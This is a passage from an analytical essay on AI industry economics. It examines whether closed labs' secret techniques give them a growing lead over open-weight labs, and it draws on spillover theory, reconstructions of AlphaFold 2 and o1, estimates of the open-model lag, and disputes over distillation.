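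The law prevents only some of this. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that trade-secret law doesn't cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience, so researchers can take their know-how to a new employer. This seems to matter more in AI than in other computing work. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) finds that firms' productivity gain from AI staff who arrive from other firms is two to three times the gain from other IT staff who do so, after accounting for the scale of labour.

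Researchers who leave one closed lab may take their knowledge to another, which doesn't help open labs. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are about twice as high. Some people move from closed labs to open ones, for example from OpenAI to Mistral, but the best-paid jobs draw people the other way. Job changes can therefore carry knowledge from open labs to closed ones as well as from closed labs to open ones.

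Aschenbrenner also believes labs could protect their secrets if they tried. Many employees may know the general idea behind a breakthrough, but probably only dozens need the important details, and a lab could vet and monitor those people. He compares the labs to trading firms, some of which keep their edge even though an employee could give away the essentials in an hour.

Secrecy can also work when rivals could find the answer themselves. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite was suitable for a nuclear reactor. A German physicist measured graphite wrongly and had no published result to check against, so the German project turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner thinks this mistake doomed the project. An open lab might similarly test the right idea with the wrong settings and give it up, not knowing that a closed lab already uses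 it.

Aschenbrenner estimates that ordinary algorithmic progress is worth about 3.2 times as much compute each year (half an order of magnitude). At that rate, a closed lab needs two years of progress that nobody else shares to gain a lead worth 10 times as much compute, and four years to gain one worth 100 times. If secrets leak after six months, closed labs' own findings put them only 1.8 times ahead. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead if they could defend their secrets. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones in December 2026. This suggests that open labs have found some way to keep up, but it doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, because his forecast depended on security that he said the labs lacked.

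### What the secrets are worth

Most of the improvement in the best models may come from larger training runs, with secret techniques playing a minor part. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tested this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, came from training compute, the period of release, the company, and everything specific to the model.

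They measured scores in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 on this scale, so they could convert any other effect into a compute multiplier. For example, models from the last part of the period scored 0.69 higher than those from the first part, for the same company and compute. Progress shared by the whole field was therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

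The table applies their estimates to the best models of the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Adjusted for guessing, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by the whole field | +0.7 |
| Difference between OpenAI and Meta | +0.3 |
| Everything specific to the two models | −1.3 |
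| Total (parts don't add up exactly because of rounding) | +2.5 |

Compute grew almost 5,000-fold between the two models, which would have more than accounted for the improvement. Shared progress contributed about twice as much as the difference between the companies. By these estimates, OpenAI got about 2.2 times as much out of its compute as Meta, which at the time still released its best models openly. That figure is uncertain because the margin of error is too wide to distinguish OpenAI clearly from small developers.

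Mertens and colleagues call the company effect "secret sauce", but it includes good training data, larger models that help to teach smaller ones, and engineering skill, as well as secret techniques. The estimates are highest for Microsoft and Nvidia, at around 60 times the efficiency of small developers. Both companies release small models with downloadable weights, so a developer can have a large company effect without being a closed lab.

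Secrets could still be valuable despite the study's findings. The study explains how the best models improved over two years in which compute grew enormously. At any one time, though, two rivals may have similar amounts of compute, and a multiplier of 2.2 could decide which has the better model. The compute figures for some important closed models are outside estimates. The study also leaves out models that reason at length before answering, and OpenAI kept the method behind the first of those secret. When the researchers added ten such models, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor.

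The argument also requires closed labs to find things that open labs don't find for themselves. According to OpenAI's Mark Chen, DeepSeek independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. If half of each side's yearly gain comes from things the other side discovers at the same time, closed labs' lead after three years of permanent secrecy is 2.6 instead of 6.7.

### When a lead in efficiency stops mattering

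A growing lead in efficiency doesn't always produce a growing difference that users would notice. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) separates measures with a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right, from measures without one, such as the length of the tasks it can complete. The paper compares a leading lab, whose spending on training grows exponentially, with a developer on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and shared techniques. On any measure with a ceiling, the poorer developer eventually catches up, because the leader can't improve beyond the ceiling. An ordinary phone can now beat the world chess champion, so someone who only wants to win against people gains nothing from a stronger program.

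Based on figures from Mertens's group, a closed lab with a 6.7-fold lead in efficiency and the same computing budget as an open lab would score about 66% on a test where the open lab scores 50%, and about 97% where the open lab scores 95%.

The difference can last on a measure without a ceiling. Suppose a task has n steps and a model has a probability ε of failing at each one. The model completes the whole task half the time when n is about 0.69/ε. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5% raises the success rate on a single step by only half a percentage point, but it doubles the length of task the model can complete half the time, from about 69 steps to about 139.

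Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. On that basis, a 6.7-fold lead in efficiency would cut errors by a quarter and let a lab do tasks a third longer. In the two-sided model with permanent secrecy, closed labs could do tasks almost three times as long as open labs could after ten years.

Fogelson's group also considers secret techniques. Secrecy could greatly slow the poorer developer's progress, but on measures with a ceiling that developer still catches up eventually, provided that shared progress never stops entirely. Catching up may take a very long time, and the gap normally grows before it shrinks. A company that sells access to its models earns its money in the meantime. Some rewards, such as a government contract awarded for the best model, also go only to the leading developer, however small its lead.

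### Evidence from contests

Yin and Wang wanted to explain why progress in science and technology comes in bursts separated by long pauses. They collected 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks, from finding better superconductors to driving faster laps in Formula 1. In their model, each attempt is either a fresh start or a small change to the best solution so far. Most new records come from small changes, which only someone who can see the best solution can make.

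They tested one consequence on 19 programming contests with difficult optimisation problems. In the earlier contests, everyone could see and reuse all the entries. In the later ones, the organisers hid entries for the first two days and then opened them to all. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as closed phases of the same length. Within a single contest, records also came faster after the organisers opened the entries.

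The other test used data-science contests in which entries stayed hidden. There, the current record holder can keep adjusting the best solution, and the other contestants have to beat something they can't see. If contestants made only independent guesses, each of the first n attempts would be equally likely to be the best, so attempt n would set a record with probability 1/n. Yin and Wang predict that the success rate of contestants without access falls in this way, and that the record holder's falls only as 1/ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. Leaving out constant factors, the predictions are:

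| Attempt number | Record holder (1/ln n) | Other contestants (1/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.0001 |

The real contests roughly matched this prediction. Other contestants' success rate fell approximately as 1/n. Record holders did slightly better than predicted, since their rate stayed almost constant over a wide range.

Yin and Wang expect the same to happen in AI. A closed lab with the best model can keep refining it, while its competitors depend on rarer leaps. But the contests may be a poor guide for several reasons.

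Contest attempts cost far less than frontier training runs. The largest group of contests in the study, from the data-science site Kaggle, had about 2,800 entries each, and no lab could afford that many frontier runs. By the formulas above, the record holder's advantage grows from about 4-fold at the tenth attempt to more than 1,000-fold at the ten-thousandth. Labs can run thousands of small experiments, so they fall somewhere in between, but large training runs are too few to produce the most extreme differences.

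No contestant had one-way secrecy either. In the open phases everyone shared their work, and in the closed contests everyone hid it, so record holders had no pool of other people's solutions to draw on. The results show that sharing speeds up a group and that access to the best solution helps whoever has it, but they don't show what happens when one contestant reads everyone else's entries and hides its own. Skill may also explain part of the record holders' success, since the best contestants are the most likely to hold records. A count of records also doesn't measure how large each improvement was.

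The two-sided model roughly shows how the results might combine. Suppose openness lets open labs make 2.3 times as many equally valuable discoveries, so that their own findings improve their efficiency by a factor of 2^2.3 = 4.9 a year, while the factor for closed labs stays at 2.

| | Both sides equally fast | Open labs 2.3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Closed labs' lead after three years if nothing leaks | 6.7 | 5.4 |
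| Closed labs' lead if findings leak after six months | 1.19 | 0.95 |

If closed labs keep everything secret, faster discovery hardly helps open labs catch up, because closed labs adopt each new finding three months later. If closed labs' findings leak after six months, the same increase in speed puts open labs slightly ahead.

### When labs change how much research they do

So far each side's pace has been fixed, but a company that can copy its competitors may decide to do less research of its own. Amir and Wooders (2000), in *One-Way Spillovers, Endogenous Innovator/Imitator Roles, and Research Joint Ventures*, analyse this decision for two identical firms. The firms first choose how much to spend on research that makes production cheaper, and then compete to sell their products. Some of the resulting knowledge passes between them, but only in one direction. Amir and Wooders prove that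 the firms never choose the same amount of research. One becomes the innovator and the other the imitator, and they end up different in size. The more research one firm does, the less worthwhile it is for the other to do its own.

Cosandier, De Feo and Knauff (2017), in *Equal treatment and socially optimal R&D in duopoly with one-way spillovers*, explain that in models with one-way spillovers, know-how flows only from the firm that does more research to the firm that does less. If one firm's research cuts its costs by $10 per unit and the other's by $4, and half of the difference spills over, the second firm saves $7 after paying only for research worth $4, and the first still saves $10. "One-way" means something different here than it does for open and closed labs, because neither firm has chosen to publish or to keep secrets.

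In this theory, the firms that do more research are the innovators, and the others copy from them. If closed labs do more research than open labs, the theory therefore has open labs copying from closed ones, which is the reverse of one-way secrecy. The theory still applies in showing that firms with equal abilities can end up permanently unequal just because knowledge flows unevenly between them.

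The theory doesn't settle whether the innovator or the imitator does better. *Effects of One-Way Spillovers on Market Shares, Industry Price, Welfare* (1999) finds that market shares and profits depend on the size of the spillovers and the cost of research. In a later version of the model, *Endogenous heterogeneity in duopoly with deterministic one-way spillovers* (Gama, Maret and Masson, 2018), the imitator can do better. The inequality disappears in *Endogenous R&D symmetry in linear duopoly with one-way spillovers* (Tesoriere, 2005), where firms can also choose when to invest in research. The only stable outcome there is that they invest at the same time and nothing spills over.

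*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers the opposite extreme, in which every lab publishes its findings at once and so none can get ahead. The labs in this model also share a risk of catastrophe that rises with the pace of research, which gives them good reason to slow down once they can't win the race. In one illustrative calculation, three racing labs get through a period of very rapid AI progress in 18 months. With immediate publication they take 69 months, the same as under a common limit on research. If Gan is right, secrecy affects how much research labs do as well as how they share the results. Closed labs' own findings might then improve their efficiency by much less than a factor of 2 a year if they had to publish them.

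### Copying and the ten-fold gap in compute

What a lab can do depends on its computing power as well as its efficiency. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese open labs, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. It concludes that poorer labs probably can't make up for a ten-fold gap by copying the leaders' techniques. Richer labs can also easily copy poorer ones that release their models. If a technique doubles the efficiency of both, the richer lab keeps its ten-fold advantage in compute.

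In the two-sided model, a lab's effective compute is its budget multiplied by its efficiency. If closed labs have ten times the budget, the results are:

| What happens to closed labs' findings | Closed labs' lead in efficiency | Closed labs' lead in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides share everything immediately | 1 | 10 |
| They leak after six months | 1.19 | 11.9 |
| They never leak (after one year) | 1.7 | 17 |
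| They never leak (after three years) | 6.7 | 67 |

If secrets leak after six months, nearly all of the closed labs' lead comes from their larger budgets. Techniques become as important as money only if the secrets never leak, and even then the efficiency lead takes about three and a half years to reach tenfold.

Epoch AI also points out that a lab that learns a technique still has to build a model that uses it. An open lab that learned all of a closed lab's methods on the day of a release might need three months to train a new model, and the closed lab would keep improving in the meantime. Closed labs also have to wait when they copy something that requires a new training run. The two delays cancel out unless one side trains new models more often, which a lab with more chips can do.

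Copying doesn't make research cheap either. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more of their compute on experiments than on final training runs. The essay cites an estimate from other industries that a company's market value rises by 2 to 3% when firms with similar technology raise their total research spending by 10%. That isn't directly comparable with gains in AI, but it suggests that the benefit from other firms' research is far too small to offset a ten-fold disadvantage.

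Epoch AI finds that one kind of copying, training on a stronger model's answers, clearly favours poorer labs. It guesses that this could narrow a ten-fold gap several-fold. A closed lab can therefore lose part of its lead even if it keeps all its methods secret. It can prevent this by reserving its best model for its own staff or selected customers, but it then loses some of the sales that fund its larger computing budget.

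## The argument that knowledge flowing back erodes the advantage

One-way secrecy gives closed labs a growing advantage only if they can keep their findings secret. Those findings can reach open labs through staff moves, publication, reconstruction or leaks, a process called return flow. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a law article, argues that AI capabilities "spread like wildfire" and that leads disappear within months. Its main example is the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe a repeating cycle in which a closed lab jumps ahead, then other labs work out what it did, copy it and close the gap.

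Big breakthroughs become public, often within a year. But a small gap between open and closed models is poor evidence of how fast techniques leak, because the gap also depends on computing power, data and training on rivals' outputs.

### How closed labs' techniques get out

Researchers who change jobs carry the most detailed knowledge, including which attempts failed. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, makes such moves easy by voiding nearly all agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Companies there have to rely on trade-secret law instead. In September 2025, for example, xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI engineers to obtain xAI's secrets, which OpenAI denied.

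Both companies in that case are closed labs, and much of the knowledge that moves with staff probably stays among closed labs. Epoch AI notes that firms also learn from their neighbours, which favours the rich labs clustered around San Francisco. Most of the strongest open labs are in China, and the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay there.

Closed labs also reveal the direction of their work. Before it released o1, OpenAI published a paper on rewarding the individual steps of a model's reasoning and hired Noam Brown, known for his poker-playing programs. Cloutier and colleagues think both pointed to reasoning models. By mid-2024, they write, every major lab was publishing research on giving models more computation when they answer. Competitors can learn from such hints where to look, but not how to train the model.

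Stolen files could reveal much more. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Court cases can't show how common such theft is, since they cover only thefts that somebody noticed.

Finally, an open lab can work out a technique once it knows that a result is possible. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record. Nobody has measured how much knowledge flows through each of these channels, but this one is probably the most important for Chinese open labs because it requires no contact with the closed lab.

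### Reconstructing AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, won an international prediction contest in late 2020. Within seven months a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold.

According to Epoch AI, the team knew the outline of AlphaFold 2's design. The system compared each protein with related ones, used attention, and was trained as a single system to predict the structure. One component ensured that rotating a protein rotated the prediction in the same way. The team still had to work out the detailed architecture and the training methods, including which measures of error to minimise.

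RoseTTAFold, the academic program, got much of the way to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. On proteins from the CASP14 contest, it averaged about 80 on a 100-point scale of similarity to the true structure, while AlphaFold 2 averaged about 90. RoseTTAFold therefore fell short of a perfect score by twice as much, but by Epoch AI's rough estimate it took half as much computation to train. DeepMind published its full method on the same day as the RoseTTAFold paper, 15 July 2021, so nobody knows how long the academics would have needed to work out the rest themselves.

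### Reconstructing o1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. OpenAI had kept its method secret, so DeepSeek knew little more than that long reasoning worked. It had to find a training procedure that produced such reasoning, although it already had a suitable algorithm, GRPO, from its earlier work.

DeepSeek also seems to have needed less computation. Epoch AI estimates that R1's training took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and speculatively guesses 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. It also relays a word-of-mouth claim that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If this is true, a well-equipped closed lab reproduced them much faster than any open lab did.

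Matching o1's results took longer than building the same kind of model. Cloutier and colleagues found R1 12.1 points behind o1 on a set of reasoning tests in which the best model of the period scored 100. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. The full delay was probably longer, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

AlphaFold 2 and o1 are unrepresentative because their public success showed everyone that there was something to find. Amodei says that the techniques companies regularly discover often have a compute multiplier of only about 1.2, and an outsider can't see a gain of that size in a finished model. A closed lab could collect many of these techniques without giving any competitor a reason to look for them. Reconstruction therefore works best for the few large breakthroughs, and there is no list of smaller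 secrets that open labs have failed to find.

### How far open models are behind

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulations that redraw the benchmark results at random. The lag is six months if the open model's actual score has to be higher.

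The difference between the two rules matters because the scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 five months earlier. Kimi was behind under the stricter rule, but the margins of error are several points wide, so the two may count as level under the looser rule. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the gap, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. By this measure the gap hasn't been shrinking.

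Cloutier and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, reach a different conclusion with a different method. They divide the history of language models into three periods (early scaling, reasoning and agents), choose separate benchmarks for each, and measure how long open models took to match the period's first leading closed model. Open models took about 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, if the count starts in March 2023, when OpenAI first offered it to developers. They took 8.5 months to match o1 and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5.

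SemiAnalysis concludes that the time open models take to match the first closed model of a period halves from one period to the next. Three periods are few for such a trend, and the last figure depends on choosing Opus 4.5 as the model to match. GPT-5.2 did better on SemiAnalysis's own tests, and open models took six months to match it. By the time an open lab matches the first model of a period, the closed labs have released better ones. High scores can also mislead. Kimi K3 scored above Anthropic's Fable 5 on these tests, but SemiAnalysis's staff still prefer Fable for daily work.

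Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. This length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead means they can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models can. For open models, the length doubles every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Mozilla says the gap resets with every release cycle.

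The gap is somewhat wider on hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On the short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and in the network attack it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI research on software vulnerabilities, give later estimates.

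| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability since 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability in 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Work as agents | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
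| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| *SoK* | November 2026 | Research on software vulnerabilities | about 8 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Benchmark scores | 3 months |

These measurements use different tests and rules, so their order doesn't show a trend. Together they suggest that the best open models were usually three to eight months behind in 2026.

### What a few months are worth

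*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) finds that the gap fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations of capability. It also estimates how much buyers value capability, using weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. If two models are otherwise alike and cost the same, the one that is better by k standard deviations has e^(2.74k) times the market share of the other. A lead of 0.76 therefore multiplies the share by 8.0, and a lead of 0.39 multiplies it by 2.9.

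Even a short lead can be valuable because models lose their market quickly. A typical frontier model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves within twelve weeks of its launch period and falls by three quarters within twenty weeks. An open lab that matches the model after four months arrives after most of that share has gone, largely to newer models from other companies. OpenRouter's data leaves out big customers with negotiated contracts, who probably switch more slowly. Knowledge flowing back can stop a closed lab's lead from growing while the lab still keeps most of the commercial benefit.

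Zhang and colleagues estimate that the know-how a developer carries into its next models loses about 40 to 50% of its value a year, compared with 96% for a single model.

### Why the gap doesn't measure leakage

Release dates are a poor guide to when a lab first used a technique. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after it finished training the model. If Anthropic finished its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, as they assume for the sake of argument, 114 days passed before it released Fable. Adding either delay to a four-month gap between releases gives a lag of about eight to eleven months, assuming the open lab releases its own model immediately. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) similarly distinguishes the gap in release dates from the time others need to get an adequate substitute by any route.

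The gap also combines several causes. In simplified form:

gap in effective compute = (gap in training compute × gap in techniques) / gain from training on rivals' outputs

Suppose the leaders' effective compute grows tenfold a year. A lag of four months then corresponds to a factor of 10^(4/12), or 2.15. Very different situations produce that same number:

| Situation | Gap in training compute | Gap in techniques | Gain from rivals' outputs | Gap in effective compute |
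|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques leak at once | 2.15 | 1 | 1 | 2.15 |
| Closed labs keep useful secrets | 1 | 2.15 | 1 | 2.15 |
| Open labs are poor but train on rivals' outputs | 10 | 1 | 4.65 | 2.15 |
| Open labs have the better techniques | 10 | 0.5 | 2.33 | 2.15 |

The gap's stability is more informative than its size, because the two-sided model predicts a growing lead if secrecy is permanent, but the measured lag has stayed at a few months since 2023. This is evidence against the idea that closed labs are steadily accumulating secrets that open labs never find. It isn't conclusive, because open labs may also have gained more and more from rivals' outputs. Epoch AI's simpler explanation is that the gap in capability has stayed about the same because the gap in computing power has.

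A comparison of two models shows how hard it is to separate the causes. Epoch AI estimates that training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, about an eleventh as many. Kimi came out less than six months later and scored 148.2 on the Epoch index, close to GPT-5's 150.0. At Aschenbrenner's rate of algorithmic progress, 3.2 times a year, progress between the two releases would account for a factor of about 1.7 of the difference in compute, leaving a factor of about 6.5 in Kimi's favour.

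If OpenAI had many important secrets that Moonshot lacked, Moonshot should have needed more computation than OpenAI to reach a similar score. It apparently did not, so either Moonshot's techniques were at least as good or it compensated in some other way. However, the figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and OpenAI may not have trained it very efficiently. xAI's Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations and scored only 147.4.

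### Training on rivals' outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This can narrow the gap between open and closed models even if developers share no techniques.

Training a model on another model's answers doesn't take much data. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on about 800,000 answers from R1, which Epoch AI puts at around 4 billion tokens, less than 0.03% of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%. The Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% after this training, but the one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI points out that labs still need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own to get strong reasoning across many kinds of task.

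In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. According to Just Security, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes for MiniMax, the total would be 160 billion tokens, 40 times as many as in DeepSeek's experiment. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

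The US government's most detailed accusation followed in September, in a joint advisory by three security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (listed under its newer name, Z.AI) extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the value of this data.

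Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the listed sources include Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The original V3 and R1 were public by January 2025. The agencies may also mean later versions, but then their dates for the campaign are wrong. Moonshot's alleged sources include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. These errors weaken the advisory as evidence about particular models, but they don't show that the extraction never happened, and the American companies can see their own usage records.

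*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to scientific and technological self-reliance. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

Several analysts think efficiency explains much of the progress. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had cut the calculations in attention by an order of magnitude because they had less computing power. This fits DeepSeek Sparse Attention, but more efficient attention explains why Chinese models cost less to run on long texts more than it explains why they score so well.

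In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and expects that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. He favours sanctions on labs that extract outputs by fraud, so he has no obvious reason to understate what they gained from it.

Distillation and efficiency can both be part of the explanation. DeepSeek couldn't have copied multi-head latent attention or its routing bias from a rival's answers, and it published the experiments behind them. But a company wouldn't run thousands of false accounts to collect data of little value. If distillation narrows a ten-fold gap in compute several-fold, as Epoch AI guesses, it could account for most of the factor of 6.5 in the comparison between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5. The comparison would then provide little evidence about whether OpenAI's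 secrets had leaked.

### What would stop the return flow

Knowledge flowing back would matter less if new techniques worked only at a scale that open labs can't reach, because an open lab could then learn every detail of a technique and gain nothing from it. Epoch AI expects leading American companies to have data centres with millions of GPUs soon, while export controls limit Chinese labs' access to chips. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

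Closed labs could also tighten security. The three US agencies recommend that labs look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. These measures would reduce what competitors gain from a lab's outputs but wouldn't keep employees from leaving or stop competitors from reconstructing a visible breakthrough. For that, a closed lab would have to restrict what its own staff know, as Aschenbrenner proposed.

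A lab that kept its best models in-house would reveal even less, because competitors might not know that a new result was possible. Had OpenAI kept o1 secret, DeepSeek would have had less reason to expect long reasoning to work so soon, although published research was already pointing that way. Benchmark comparisons would not reflect the change, because they cover only models that outsiders can test. But if competitors improve as fast as the OpenRouter data suggest, a model held back for six months may have little of its lead left when it is released.

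AI systems that do research could reduce how much knowledge flows back from closed labs, even if those labs become no more secretive. Fewer people would need to know how a new technique works, so fewer could pass it on by changing employers or talking to people outside the lab. Epoch AI expects closed labs to benefit more from these systems than their poorer rivals, since closed labs can run more copies of better models. In April 2026 it described the gains as perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. Open labs can also use AI for research, including to reconstruct closed labs' methods, but with weaker models and fewer chips.

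Faster research also increases the lead that closed labs gain from a given delay. In the two-sided model, closed labs lead by a factor of 1.19 if their findings leak after six months. If AI made research three times as fast on both sides and the delays stayed the same, the lead would be 1.68. If only closed labs sped up, it would be 2.4. For the lead to stay at 1.19, closed labs' findings would have to leak after four months if both sides sped up, or after two if only closed labs did.

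## Whether open labs will keep publishing

Closed labs can benefit from others' research while keeping their own secret only as long as others publish. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and the universities stopped explaining their methods, closed labs would have to rely on their own research and on what they could learn from each other. Open labs don't have to publish, and when they do, competitors can use their methods without paying for the experiments behind them.

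### Free and selective revealing

Companies gave away useful knowledge long before language models existed. Researchers call it free revealing when an innovator voluntarily gives up exclusive rights to something and gives everyone equal access to it. Von Hippel and von Krogh argue in *Open Innovation and the Private-Collective Model for Innovation Incentives* that this can make good economic sense for the innovator as well as for society. In the private-collective model, the innovator pays for the work and everyone can use it, but the innovator gets benefits that other users don't, such as what its staff learn by doing the work.

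Most firms reveal only part of what they have. Joachim Henkel, who studies innovation management, surveyed developers of embedded Linux, the version of the Linux operating system built into devices, and received 268 valid responses. *Patterns of Free Revealing* reports that firms published 49% of their code on average and protected the rest in various ways. According to *Selective revealing in open innovation processes*, firms often published code they had no obligation to publish, and other firms helped develop it further.

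Henkel's *The Jukebox Mode of Innovation* explains how publishing can benefit even direct competitors. In his model, two firms need the same two technologies, but each depends more heavily on a different one. If each firm develops the technology it needs most and publishes it, both can have better products and higher profits than under secrecy. Chinese open labs have made a similar exchange. Moonshot built Kimi K2 with DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, and DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, which Moonshot had made to work at scale. A closed lab can use both techniques without publishing any of its own.

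### What DeepSeek's founder says

In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a journalist asked DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, whether competitors would quickly copy multi-head latent attention. Liang replied that "moats created by closed source are temporary" and that DeepSeek's real protection was its team's accumulated know-how. He said that the company lost nothing by publishing papers, and that technical staff feel a great sense of accomplishment when others follow their work.

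Pride also helps with recruiting. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: A Tragedy Foretold?* describes Chinese engineers who know that their country's firms have taken a lot of open technology for free, and who want to make something good enough for foreign firms to take. An engineer with that motive would see adoption by OpenAI or Google as a reward.

Liang apparently gave investors more commercial reasons in May 2026, in a four-hour meeting whose transcript later leaked. Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* warns that he hasn't confirmed the recording. In Wu's translation (*Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, 2026), Liang says that even if DeepSeek tells others everything, they will find its models hard to use because they also have to run them cheaply. He says he expects no loss of revenue and is willing to help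 competitors, including Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot. He also says that DeepSeek releases the same models it runs itself.

ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* infers that DeepSeek's business customers pay it to run models they could download for free. It cites DeepSeek's calculation from February 2025 that its service brought in $562,027 a day, 545% more than it cost to run. DeepSeek called that income theoretical because the calculation applied R1's full price to all use, including free and discounted use. About a sixth of that income would have covered the running costs of about $87,000 a day, though not the cost of research.

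Liang's commitment to open source seems to have weakened. In 2024 he said, "We will not change to closed source." In the leaked transcript, he says DeepSeek's strongest model "may also be open-sourced", and The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* describes this as likely. DeepSeek had also just accepted outside investment for the first time, but according to Momentum Works, Liang supplied 40% of the 50 billion yuan himself, so he probably still has a large say in what the company publishes.

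### Outside improvements and cheaper supplies

A lab that publishes a technique can benefit when others improve it. For example, other developers simplified DeepSeek's DualPipe, and Zhipu adapted DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention to the Muon optimizer. DeepSeek could read both results because their developers also published them.

Publishing can also lower the price of what a company buys. In his July 2024 essay on open AI, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had saved billions of dollars by releasing its server and data-centre designs, because suppliers standardised on them. DeepSeek may benefit similarly, since Nvidia has built several of DeepSeek's training methods into free software, and Liang told investors that Huawei itself adapts its chips to DeepSeek's models.

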